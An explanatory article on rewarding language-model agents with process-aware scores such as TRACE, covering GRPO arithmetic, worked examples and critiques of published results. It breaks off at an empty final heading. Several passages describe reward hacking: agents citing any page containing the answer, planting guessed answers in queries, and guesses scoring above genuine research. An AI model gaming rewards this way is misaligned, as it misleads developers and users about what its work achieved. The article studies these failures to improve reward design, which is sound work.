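# Training language-model agents on a process-aware evaluation score: the case for it, the ways it is gamed, and reward designs that help

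## How an agent is scored and how a reward trains it

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes text, and when that text contains a command, such as a web search, software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues. Companies and researchers use such agents to write software, operate websites and look things up. They commonly improve the agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the better-scored behaviour more likely. The score used in the update is called the reward.

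*My FAULT* (2026), a paper on agent training, notes that developers typically reward only the end of an agent's run. Several recent evaluations also measure how efficiently the agent worked, whether it recovered from errors and whether its claims rest on evidence. Such a score is process-aware because it depends on how the agent worked as well as on its final answer. Whether developers should also train agents on these scores is disputed.

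### A research agent and its trajectory

Some agents answer questions by searching the web and cite the pages they relied on. For example, a user asks such an agent in which year the architect of the Sydney Opera House won the Pritzker Prize. The agent searches for the building, opens a page and finds the name Jørn Utzon. It then searches for Utzon and the prize, reads that he won in 2003, and answers "2003" with a link to the page. It needed the name from the first search before it could run the second.

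Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a small model to do this over a copy of Wikipedia. The model generates text until it completes a search query, then pauses while a retrieval program returns five passages and the software adds them to the model's input. The model then resumes generating. A run ends when the model gives an answer, stops on its own, or reaches a limit of 10 turns or 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Larger agents run for much longer. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) puts agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-engineering setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

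A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations on one task. *TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation framework for research agents, defines the term this way. Reinforcement learning papers often use "rollout" for the same thing. In the example, the actions are the two searches, the page visits and the answer, and the observations are the search results and the text of the pages.

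An evaluation that checks only the final answer gives full marks to very different trajectories. One agent finds "2003" in two searches. Another repeats the same fruitless query eight times before finding it. A third never searches, recalls the year from its training data and attaches a link to a page it never opened. Chen and colleagues call this the "high-score illusion", and their own results include an example. Among five leading open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the most questions correctly (65.8%) but ranked fourth on their process-aware score, while AgentFounder-30B ranked first on that score with 60.1% correct. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about medicine, finance and law, where an agent may skip a critical step or invent a tool call and still produce an acceptable answer.

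### Results, whole runs and single steps

An outcome reward is a training reward that depends only on the final result. For the research agent, it could be 1 if the answer matches "2003" and 0 otherwise. A process reward is a training reward, or part of one, that depends on the steps taken. For example, it could be a deduction for every repeated search or a bonus when the cited page supports the answer.

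It is easy to confuse this with a separate matter, which is whether the number belongs to the whole trajectory or to one step. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the two cases as functions. For a problem p and a trajectory τ made of steps τ₁ to τₙ, a score for the whole is

r = R(p, τ)

and a score for step i is

rᵢ = R(p, τ₁ … τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ),

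which means that the grader judges each step in the light of the steps before it.

The TRACE score takes process into account but gives the whole trajectory a single number. This number, the trajectory utility, is correctness multiplied by efficiency and by a measure of evidence and error recovery. If the agent that repeated its query eight times receives a utility of 0.5, that score reflects the waste but doesn't identify which searches were wasted. Scoring each step would identify them, but it requires a step grader, usually a trained model. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining the two kinds of reward, describes such graders as prone to bias, miscalibration and exploitation. Checking the final answer is more reliable as long as the checker is reliable, but it doesn't show which steps helped.

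### From a score to an update

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on a small budget, describes the training loop. The current model makes several complete attempts at each task, and a reward function scores every attempt. The training program converts each score into an advantage, which is how much better or worse the attempt did than its comparison group. It then updates the model's weights to make the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model produces the next batch of attempts.

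Raw scores need a comparison because a score of 0.7 could be a triumph on a hard question or a fumble on an easy one. Older methods train a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict what score to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it and compares attempts at the same task with each other. For attempt i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

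Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the research agent tries the Utzon question four times and gets two right and two wrong, so that the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5 and every reward lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. This calculation of the standard deviation divides by the number of attempts, as in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026); dividing by one fewer would give advantages of about ±0.87. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages would be ±0.5. All of these versions also limit the update, typically by stopping the training signal from moving a token's probability more than about 20% from its value when the model made the attempt.

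With an outcome reward, every token the model wrote in an attempt receives the same advantage. If one of the two correct attempts included six pointless searches, the update reinforces those searches exactly as much as the search that found the answer. In an example from Zhang, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins a run, and dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake. With step scores, tokens in different parts of one attempt can receive different advantages. In the step-scored version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the current step and those after it.

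If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A process-aware score breaks such ties. Suppose all four attempts are right and their utilities are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The mean is 0.7 and the advantages are about +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, so training makes the last two attempts less likely even though they are correct. Utilities of 0.72, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.69 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. So when nothing else separates the attempts, a difference of a few hundredths in a process term can affect training as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer, even if it is only noise in the grader.

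How often attempts tie seems to matter, though the evidence is mixed. Jayadas and colleagues compared a strict reward, which gives credit only for an exact match with the reference answer, with two versions of a reward that gives partial credit for overlapping words. All three are outcome rewards and differ mainly in how often attempts receive the same score. The strict reward came last on each of three random seeds, even when the test was exact match. But they tested only one model, with 0.8 billion parameters, and they cite a study of larger models in which partial credit did worse because the model stopped giving final answers.

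### Why a good measure can make a poor reward

Nobody can compute "good research" directly, so designers reward something they can compute. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the behaviour the designer wants. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true objective as r\* and the proxy as r̃, and call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. The gap may be small for ordinary outputs and large for strange ones. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward hacking is what this looks like in training: the model raises the proxy reward in ways that fail to improve the intended behaviour, or that worsen it. (Some formal work reserves the term for cases where the true objective actually falls.)

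Suppose the research agent's designer wants honest citations and adds a bonus to the reward whenever the cited page contains the answer. Before training, this is a decent test, because an agent that cites a page containing "2003" has usually read about the prize there. After training on the bonus, the agent may have learned to cite any page that contains "2003", and many pages do. If so, it gets the bonus more often while its citations get worse.

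This is why success at ranking existing agents is weak evidence that a score will work as a reward. Existing agents were not tuned to the score, so their scores tend to rise with real quality, and the evaluator only has to put them in roughly the right order. Training changes which trajectories are scored. It samples attempts, reinforces those that score highest for whatever reason, and repeats this thousands of times. If a trick raises the score and the model hits on it even occasionally, training makes it more common. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation later moves the model towards unusual outputs on which the proxy no longer tracks quality.

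*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) found a related gap with software-engineering agents. The team trained models to read a whole trajectory and estimate the probability that the agent had fixed the bug. Two of these graders performed almost equally well on the usual test, where the grader picks the most promising of several attempts. Grader A improved results by 4.7% and grader B by 4.5%. But when they were used as rewards, training with A improved the agent smoothly, while training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed. Picking the best attempt only requires the top of the ranking to be right, whereas training uses the score of every attempt. Grader B was worse at telling solved attempts from unsolved ones across the whole range, and its probabilities were about three times further from the actual success rates.

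This result has two limits. Grader B may have failed because its scores were noisy, with no trick for the agent to find, and the test involved picking among attempts, whereas TRACE ranks agents. The result still shows that two scores can be equally good for selecting attempts but completely different as rewards. Research on reward models for chat assistants is consistent with this. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that accuracy on its benchmark is a good predictor of how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, but treats that accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), part of the reason is that ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although some do not harm training and a few help it.

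The danger also depends on what a term in the score measures. Some terms measure things the user wants for their own sake, such as a lower running cost. If the research agent costs less to run after training, the user benefits from the saving whatever caused it. The agent may have saved money by skipping a check it should have made, at the expense of something else the user cares about, but the designer can address that by giving the other thing more weight. Other terms are only proxies. TRACE measures the usefulness of a search partly by how closely the retrieved text resembles the correct answer. Users want the agent to find something that bears on the question, and resemblance can rise without that, for instance if the agent guesses "2003" and puts the guess into its queries so that matching text comes back. Giving such a term more weight would make the problem worse.

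The distinction is not always clear. The number of searches is nearly a direct measure of the resources an agent uses, but an agent could make fewer searches and read much longer pages. Even the correctness check is partly a stand-in, since it compares the answer with a stored reference that may be wrong or too narrowly worded.

### Three positions

Chen and colleagues suggest training on the score in the last sentence of their paper, where they write that the utility "can serve as a reward signal for agent optimization". Their experiments rank nine existing agents and compare four established ways of training one base model, but none uses the utility as a reward. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design machine-learning algorithms, has a finely graded score that its designers intended for training as well as evaluation. They argue that a pass-or-fail reward gives no direction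 when most attempts fail. Their score grades results, not process, so their argument supports denser feedback but doesn't address whether to reward efficiency or evidence.

Others reward only the result. The best-known precedent is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reports on a reasoning model trained with GRPO. According to Zhang, the model learned long chains of reasoning from a reward based only on whether its answers to mathematics problems were correct. Supporters of this approach believe that a process-aware score adds more ways to cheat than it adds guidance, and that the agent will learn good habits where they help it succeed.

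The remaining position is that the score should be used only for measurement. Gritta and colleagues argue that an evaluation of agents has to include the process, especially in critical applications. Goodhart's law gives a reason not to train on that evaluation. If developers train on the measure that reveals skipped steps and invented evidence, they may no longer be able to tell whether the agent still does these things.

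## The TRACE trajectory score, term by term

Chen and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong published TRACE at the ACM Web Conference in April 2026 to address the high-score illusion. Training on the utility, as they suggest, would reinforce whatever raises it, so the details of its formula matter more in training than in a ranking.

### How the parts combine

The trajectory utility is

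U = A × E^0.5 × Q^0.5.

A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo sets A by comparing the agent's answer with a stored one. A language model that grades an answer or a trajectory this way is a judge model. E is process efficiency, and Q is what the paper calls cognitive quality, which covers evidence and recovery from errors.

Because A multiplies the rest of the score, a wrong answer scores zero however good the research was. This is a correctness gate, a rule that rewards process only when the final answer is correct. If every attempt at a question fails, all of them score zero and GRPO gets no training signal from them, as with an outcome reward.

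The exponents are weights. With both at 0.5, the process part of the score is the geometric mean of E and Q. Under an ordinary average, an efficiency of 1 and a quality of 0 would give 0.5, but the geometric mean gives 0. Chen and colleagues chose it because they think a research process is only as strong as its weakest link. Their appendix works out how much U rises with a small improvement in one component, which is

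∂U/∂E = 0.5 × U / E,

and likewise for Q. If E is half of Q, a small gain in E therefore raises the utility twice as much as an equal gain in Q. Used as a reward, the utility pays most for improving whichever component is lower.

### Efficiency

Efficiency compares a small bonus for long tasks with the cost of the run:

E = (1 + γ ln T) / (1 + ln Σ cₜpₜ).

T is the number of actions, cₜ is the cost of action t, pₜ is an added cost for redundant actions, and Σ adds up the costs of all the actions. With the published setting of γ = 0.05, the numerator is about 1.12 for ten actions and 1.20 for 60, the most tool calls the evaluation allows. Because of the logarithm in the denominator, each further unit of cost lowers efficiency less than the one before. For example, going from 5 units to 10 lowers it more than going from 30 to 35.

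The surcharge depends on whether an action found anything new. An encoder, which is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, processes both the true answer and each observation. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the cosine similarity between two lists is close to 1 for near-identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If sₜ is the similarity between observation t and the true answer, the marginal information gain is

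gₜ = max(0, sₜ − the highest earlier s).

An observation thus counts as a gain only if it resembles the true answer more closely than every observation before it. When two actions in a row bring no gain, the second has its cost multiplied by

pₜ = 1 + α × (similarity of observation t to observation t − 1).

In all other cases pₜ is 1. With α = 0.5 the surcharge can't exceed 50%.

The encoder is sentence-transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, which is meant for sentences and short paragraphs, according to its documentation. By default, it drops everything after the first 384 word pieces. Unless the evaluation software first splits web pages into passages, a long article with the answer halfway down could register as no gain.

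### Evidence and recovery

Cognitive quality is an ordinary weighted average,

Q = βG + (1 − β)R,

with β = 0.5. G is evidence grounding and R is reasoning robustness.

For grounding, the evaluator splits the final answer into N separate claims. An entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another, then compares each claim with the evidence cited for it. TRACE uses DeBERTa-v3-large for this. Grounding is the geometric mean of the probabilities:

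G = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N).

Suppose an answer makes three claims with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.01. Their geometric mean is 0.20, compared with an ordinary average of 0.62, so one unsupported claim lowers the grounding score sharply. The effect is weaker in longer answers. With nineteen claims at 0.95 and one at 0.01, the score is still about 0.76.

Robustness concerns "information traps", which are plausible but misleading pieces of information that the benchmark's designers planted. If an agent falls into a trap at step t, its recovery delay is the number of steps until the next positive information gain. With D as the average delay over all the traps the agent met,

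R = exp(−λD).

The published λ is 0.1, so a delay of one step gives 0.90, three steps give 0.74 and ten give 0.37. The formula is undefined when an agent never recovers, and also when it meets no traps, because there is nothing to average. The natural default for a run without traps is 1.

### Scoring a ten-action run

This example uses the previous section's question about the year the architect of the Sydney Opera House won the Pritzker Prize. The stored answer is "Jørn Utzon won the Pritzker Prize in 2003", and the planted trap is a page that credits the building to Peter Hall, who took over the project from Utzon. All the similarities and probabilities below are invented.

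| Step | Action | Similarity to true answer | Gain | Surcharge factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the architect | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 2 | Opens the page that credits Hall | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Searches for Hall and the prize | 0.28 | 0 | 1.30 |
| 4 | Rewords that search | 0.27 | 0 | 1.45 |
| 5 | Opens an article that names Utzon | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 6 | Searches for Utzon and the prize | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1 |
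| 7 | Opens the prize's page on Utzon | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 8 | Searches for a second source | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | Opens it and finds the same year | 0.78 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 10 | Gives the answer | none | none | 1 |

Step 4 has the largest surcharge because its results are almost the same as step 3's (a similarity of 0.9, so 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45). Chen and colleagues don't publish the costs of the actions, so we assume that each costs 1. We also assume that the best similarity before the first step is 0, and that the final answer has no surcharge because it returns no observation.

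The costs then add up to 11.10, and efficiency is

E = (1 + 0.05 × ln 10) / (1 + ln 11.10) = 1.115 / 3.407 = 0.327.

The agent's answer makes three claims: that Utzon designed the building, that he won the prize in 2003 and that he left the project before its completion. The entailment model gives them 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, so G is the cube root of 0.513, or 0.80. The agent fell into the trap at step 2 and made its next gain at step 5, a delay of three steps, so R = exp(−0.3) = 0.74. Cognitive quality is halfway between them, at 0.77. The answer is correct, and therefore

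U = 1 × √(0.327 × 0.771) = 0.50.

The surcharges barely affect this result, since efficiency would be 0.338 without them instead of 0.327. The number of actions matters more. If the agent had skipped steps 8 and 9, in which it checked the year against a second source, its utility would have risen to 0.52.

The agent from the previous section that answers from memory cites a page it never opened. If that page doesn't support the answer, G is close to 0. The agent took one action, so its efficiency is 1. It met no trap, so R is 1 by the natural default and Q is 0.5. Its utility is √0.5, or 0.71, well above the 0.50 of the agent that did the research. Even a faultless four-action run, with perfect evidence and no traps, would score only 0.67. The weakest-link principle fails here because it applies between E and Q but not inside Q, where a full mark for robustness makes up for missing evidence.

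These figures assume a cost of 1 per action, which can't be the cost behind the published results. At that cost, an average efficiency of 0.68, among the lowest in the paper, would mean that typical runs had fewer than two actions. For runs of ten actions, the published averages imply a cost of roughly 0.13 to 0.19 per action. But costs that low break the formula for short runs, because the denominator is negative when the total cost is below about 0.37, and efficiency can be far greater than 1 just above that point. So the authors probably normalised or capped the costs in a way the formula doesn't show.

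Because of the logarithm, changing the unit of cost does more than rescale the score. At a cost of 1 per action, the example run has an efficiency of 0.33 and a cognitive quality of 0.77, so a small gain in efficiency is worth about 2.4 times as much as an equal gain in quality. At 0.1 per action, efficiency is 1.01 and utility is 0.88, and a small gain in quality is worth more than an equal gain in efficiency. A developer who trains on the score has to choose these costs, and the choice determines whether the agent is rewarded more for improving efficiency or quality.

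### The benchmark and the main results

The robustness term needs planted traps, so Chen and colleagues built DeepResearch-Bench, a set of 650 tasks. They extracted research concepts, such as hypotheses and limitations, from expert-verified academic seminars and had an agent called TaskWeaver turn these into questions. Each task comes with an oracle trajectory, a stored route to the solution. The main subset, TRACE-Core, has 500 tasks, a fifth of them with traps. A second subset of 100 tasks, all with traps, tests self-correction.

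The remaining 50 tasks are very hard, and TRACE uses them for a separate measure that doesn't enter the utility. This measure is the smallest opening part of the oracle trajectory that an agent must be given to succeed at least 90% of the time. AgentFounder-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 each solved 4% of these tasks unaided, but AgentFounder needed on average 22% of the solution as a hint, while DeepSeek needed 35%.

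The table shows the nine agents' scores on TRACE-Core. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the utility multiplied by the share of correct answers.

| Agent | Correct | Utility | Efficiency | Cognitive quality | Utility × share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.2% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.665 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro-DeepResearch | 75.4% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.664 |
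| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8% | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.428 |
| WebSailor-V2-30B | 62.5% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.488 |
| AgentFounder-30B | 60.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.487 |
| ReSum-GRPO | 58.8% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.441 |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.2% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.342 |
| WebSailor-72B | 54.1% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.368 |
| ReAct (Qwen-30B) | 48.3% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.285 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has much lower utility than AgentFounder-30B, mostly because its efficiency is low. Chen and colleagues suggest that its large size makes its trajectories costly. But the efficiency formula doesn't include model size, unless the unpublished action costs account for it. If they do, part of DeepSeek's low score reflects what the model costs to run rather than how it searched.

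### Averages that don't fit the formula

The paper's pseudocode gives a failed task a utility of 0 and includes it in the average. Since utility is at most 1, an agent's average cannot exceed its share of correct answers, but eight of the nine agents' averages do. AgentFounder solved 60.1% of the tasks, so its average could be at most 0.601, but the table lists 0.81. DeepSeek's average of 0.65 is just below its limit of 0.658, but would require an average utility of almost 0.99 on the tasks it solved, which its efficiency of 0.68 rules out. The mismatch is larger on BrowseComp-en, a public benchmark of hard web searches, where DeepSeek answered 30.0% correctly and has an average utility of 0.55.

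The most likely explanation is that the published averages cover only solved tasks. This would make the numbers consistent, since each agent's average utility on TRACE-Core is somewhat below the geometric mean of its average efficiency and quality, as expected. If so, the average utility over all tasks is the published utility times the share correct, shown in the last column of the table. That column is calculated from rounded figures and does not appear in the paper.

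It removes AgentFounder's lead. WebSailor-V2 gets 0.488 and AgentFounder 0.487, a difference much smaller than the rounding error. It also removes Gemini's lead over OpenAI Deep Research. DeepSeek still drops from first to fourth among the five leading open models, which supports the paper's broader point that the agent with the most correct answers isn't the best when the score includes process.

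Another drawback of averaging over solved tasks is that each agent is judged on a different set of tasks. An agent that solves only easy questions will tend to have short, tidy runs, while one that also solves hard questions adds long, messy runs to its average and looks less efficient. This could explain some of DeepSeek's low efficiency. Training would avoid this problem if each attempt got its own utility, including zeros, and it would then optimize a quantity that corresponds to the last column.

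Some of the public benchmark results may have been copied from earlier papers, although Chen and colleagues describe running all the agents in one common framework. Their shares of correct answers for WebSailor-V2, 35.3% on BrowseComp-en and 74.1% on the general-assistant benchmark GAIA, are identical to those in *WebSailor-V2* (2025), which introduced the agent. New runs would be unlikely to match old ones to the decimal. For AgentFounder, they give 31.5% on BrowseComp-en, but *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), which introduced that agent, reports 39.9% there and 31.5% on another benchmark, HLE, so the figure may have been taken from the wrong column. The difference affects the ranking. When utility is multiplied by the share correct, AgentFounder ranks below WebSailor-V2 on BrowseComp-en with 31.5% but above it with 39.9%.

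### What training on the score would require

Every training question would need a known answer, because both the correctness check and the information gain use it. The information gain compares each observation with the true answer, and the redundancy surcharge and the recovery delay both depend on the gain. A developer could therefore compute the utility on a prepared set of questions but not on the open-ended requests of real users. *Beyond the Final Answer* presents a different evaluation, also called TRACE, that doesn't need reference trajectories. It collects what the agent has found so far in an "evidence bank" and evaluates later steps against it.

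The robustness term also requires labelled traps, and nobody has labelled the misleading pages on the open web. If the term defaults to 1 without them, half of the cognitive quality score is the same for every attempt. This would apply even to most of TRACE-Core, where four tasks in five have no trap.

The developer also has to run three models besides the agent: the encoder on every observation, the entailment model on every claim and the judge model on every final answer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4-Turbo, the published judge. Later users must choose another judge, and their scores may not be comparable with the published ones.

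Chen and colleagues did not train any agent on the utility, so no agent had a chance to adapt to it. They compared four existing training methods, all applied to Qwen-30B-Base. AgentFounder's method gave the highest utility (0.80) and the most correct answers (58.2%), while ReSum's gave the highest efficiency (0.92). The comparison shows that the score can be used to distinguish training methods.

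Two other works named TRACE do report training runs, but neither used the trajectory utility. *Turn-level Reward Assignment via Credit Estimation* (2026) used a mixture of outcome and turn-level rewards to raise a 4-billion-parameter search agent's score on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark from 7.2 to 35.6. *Toulmin-based Reasoning Assessment through Constructive Elements* (2026) added a measure of argument structure to the reward of a small reasoning model and reported better results on mathematics and science questions.

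## The case for training on the score

Chen and colleagues propose the utility as a reward but don't argue for it. Researchers who train agents on similar rewards do argue for them, mostly starting from the fact that an outcome reward doesn't depend on how the agent reached its answer.

### Lucky answers

Suppose one attempt at the Utzon question finds the prize page and reads the year there, while another guesses 2003 from memory. Both are correct, so an outcome reward gives both the same advantage, and training makes both guessing and research more likely. *HaPRL* (2026), a paper on agents that answer questions about images by searching, calls such guesses "lucky" correct trajectories. da Costa and Souza Filho, in *LLM Agents for Search via Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Level Self-Evaluation*, treat a correct answer from memory as the worst error a search agent can make, because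 it undermines the agent's reliability.

Good results from poor runs seem to be fairly common. *ProcBench* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for process defects, such as duplicated steps and outdated context, in the runs of coding agents. Across 11 combinations of agent and model on 200 tasks, the rate of "fragile success", roughly a solved task with a badly flawed run, ranged from 10.8% to 20.2%. The defects most strongly associated with failure were steps that achieved nothing and overlong chains of actions. Better habits might therefore bring more correct answers, though hard tasks probably cause both the long runs and the failures.

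An outcome reward discourages guessing in the long run if guesses fail more often than searches. If guessing works on half of the training questions and searching works on 80%, guesses get lower advantages on average. Lucky answers do lasting damage when guessing works about as well as searching during training but fails in use. For example, the training questions may cover well-known facts the model has memorised, while users ask about last week's news. The argument is therefore strongest where the training questions differ most from the ones users ask.

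It also assumes that the score ranks lucky answers below researched ones, which the TRACE formula may not do. In the previous section's worked example, the agent that answered from memory had a utility of 0.71, and the agent that did the research had 0.50. In a group of just these two attempts, an outcome reward would treat them equally, while the utility would give the guess an advantage of +1 and the researched answer −1. To discourage guessing, a developer would have to set the action costs and the default for runs without traps so that the researched answer scores higher in such cases.

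### One number for dozens of actions

Outcome rewards also give little guidance in long runs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes them as often too sparse for searches with many steps.

In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent's training can recover the missing information. They used PPO, an older method in which a second network, the critic, predicts rewards. They sampled several actions from the same point in a task, continued the task to the end several times after each action, and checked whether the critic's ranking of the actions matched the results. The ranking became less accurate with distance from the end of the task, and was close to chance for the most distant third of decisions.

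This is a good argument for scoring steps, but the trajectory utility is a single number, like an outcome reward. With either one, the agent would have to learn from averages over many groups which searches to avoid.

TRACE calculates the information gain step by step, and a developer could give it as a reward after each search instead of using it only in the total. *OASES* (2026) describes a similar reward. After each search turn, the model tries to answer the question with what it has found so far, and the turn's reward is the improvement in that answer. The final answer gets an outcome reward as usual. Unlike TRACE, which checks whether the retrieved text resembles the answer, OASES checks whether the search helped the agent answer.

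### When every attempt is right

*ARBOR* (2026), another paper on search agents, argues that process rewards matter most when every attempt in a group has the same outcome, because the outcome reward then gives the agent nothing to learn from.

Suppose four correct attempts have utilities of 0.74, 0.74, 0.55 and 0.55. An outcome reward gives none of them an advantage. With the utility as the reward, each attempt lies 0.095 from the mean of 0.645, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the agent learns to prefer the first two attempts.

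When all four attempts in a group are correct but two score 0.19 lower in utility, the higher pair gets advantages of +1 and the lower pair −1. An outcome reward gives the same advantages to two right and two wrong answers, so training moves the model away from the lower-scoring correct attempts as strongly as it would from wrong ones. The same difference in utility has much less effect when the group also contains wrong attempts. With utilities of 0.74, 0.55, 0 and 0, the advantages are about +1.27, +0.69, −0.98 and −0.98. Training reinforces both correct attempts, and the process terms separate their advantages by 0.58 instead of 2.

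How often each kind of group occurs depends on the agent's success rate. The table shows this for four independent attempts at each question.

| Success rate per attempt | All four wrong | Mixed | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.6% | 34.4% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 87.5% | 6.3% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 58.9% | 41.0% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 34.4% | 65.6% |

With a correctness-gated score, the agent learns only from mixed and all-correct groups. In the all-correct groups, the training signal comes from the process terms alone. With four attempts per question, about one in fifteen of the groups it learns from is all correct at a success rate of 50%, and about two in three are at 90%. So as the tasks become easier for the agent, its training depends more on the process terms. Larger groups delay this. With 16 attempts per question and a success rate of 90%, only 19% of groups are all correct.

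Supporters of process rewards want the process score to gain influence as the agent improves, since an agent that already answers correctly should next learn to do so efficiently and with good evidence. But errors in the process score gain influence too. Such scores can be much more reliable for some defects than for others. On a scale where 1 means no missed defects and no false alarms, the detectors that He and colleagues built range from 0.85 for duplicated steps to 0.53 for the defect that is hardest to detect. Developers can weaken the growing influence of these errors by changing how they normalise the rewards.

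### When every attempt is wrong

With the correctness gate in *HaPRL*, as in TRACE, the agent learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. The criticism that outcome rewards are too sparse therefore applies equally to a gated score. At a success rate of 10%, the agent learns nothing from about two-thirds of the groups under either reward.

Removing the gate makes these groups useful, but it also means training can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose the reward is the process score, plus 1 if the answer is correct, and four wrong attempts have process scores of 0.74, 0.74, 0.55 and 0.55. The advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training reinforces the two wrong attempts with higher process scores as strongly as it would reinforce right answers over wrong ones. This could help early in training if good habits later lead to correct answers, but it could also teach the agent to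 earn high process scores while still getting the answer wrong.

### A five-part reward for tool use

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to use tools such as calendars, bank accounts and file systems. The tools ran on 20 simulated services that kept track of changes, so a transfer lowered the account balance for the rest of the run. The reward doesn't check a final answer. It mostly compares the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence:

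R = 0.5 × validity + 0.5 × coverage + 0.15 × efficiency + 0.2 × tool names + 0.1 × argument values.

Validity measures whether the agent's calls are well formed and run without errors. Coverage is the share of reference steps that the agent completed in the right order. The tool-name bonus is the share of the agent's calls that use a tool from the reference, and the last term checks the values the agent passed to the tools.

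Coverage alone would encourage the agent to make as many calls as possible in the hope that some match. The efficiency term counters this with a deduction for calls beyond a budget B:

efficiency = −0.5 × max(0, calls − B) / B.

The budget is one and a half times the number of reference calls, rounded up. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six. An agent that makes nine calls on that task gets −0.25 for efficiency, which lowers its total reward by about 0.04.

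After training with GRPO, all four models improved on three outside benchmarks. Two of these measure task success. Scores rose by 0.1 to 10.2 points on BFCL Multi-Turn, which tests sequences of function calls, and by 3.5 to 6.8 points on τ²-bench, which measures how many customer-service tasks the agent completes. The third, T-Eval, is closer to a process measure and grades separate tool-use skills such as planning. Scores on it rose by 1.5 to 6.5 points. The terms in the reward also improved in all but one model.

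The team compared the models trained on the reward with the original models and with models trained to imitate the same data. Training on the reward beat imitation in 11 of 12 cases. But the team didn't train any model on an outcome reward, so the results don't show whether the process terms worked better than rewarding the final result would have.

The team also retrained the 4-billion-parameter model with parts of the reward changed. The table shows the effect in points. The last column is not in the paper.

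| Change to the reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validity | −5.2 | +2.1 | −3.4 | −6.5 |
| No coverage | −2.4 | +0.4 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| No efficiency term | −4.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 | −5.7 |
| Efficiency budget without slack | −6.6 | −3.1 | +0.4 | −9.3 |
| No tool-name bonus | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −9.2 |
| No argument values | +1.6 | −4.2 | −0.6 | −3.2 |

Abdelaziz and colleagues write that removing either the efficiency penalty or the tool-name bonus lowers performance by about 9 points. These figures are sums over three benchmarks, so the average loss is about 3 points. The efficiency figure also comes from a different change, in which the team kept the penalty but set the budget to exactly the number of reference calls. Removing the penalty lowered performance by 5.7 points. On two of the three benchmarks, the strict penalty was worse than no penalty.

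Even these differences may be mostly noise. When the team generated the training data with a different model, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 6.4 points lower on BFCL Multi-Turn. They describe the results of that test as within noise, and none of the losses from single terms is much larger than 6.4 points. One of the 8-billion-parameter models also gained 3.5 points on τ²-bench although its reward barely changed during training.

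### Credit for making success more likely

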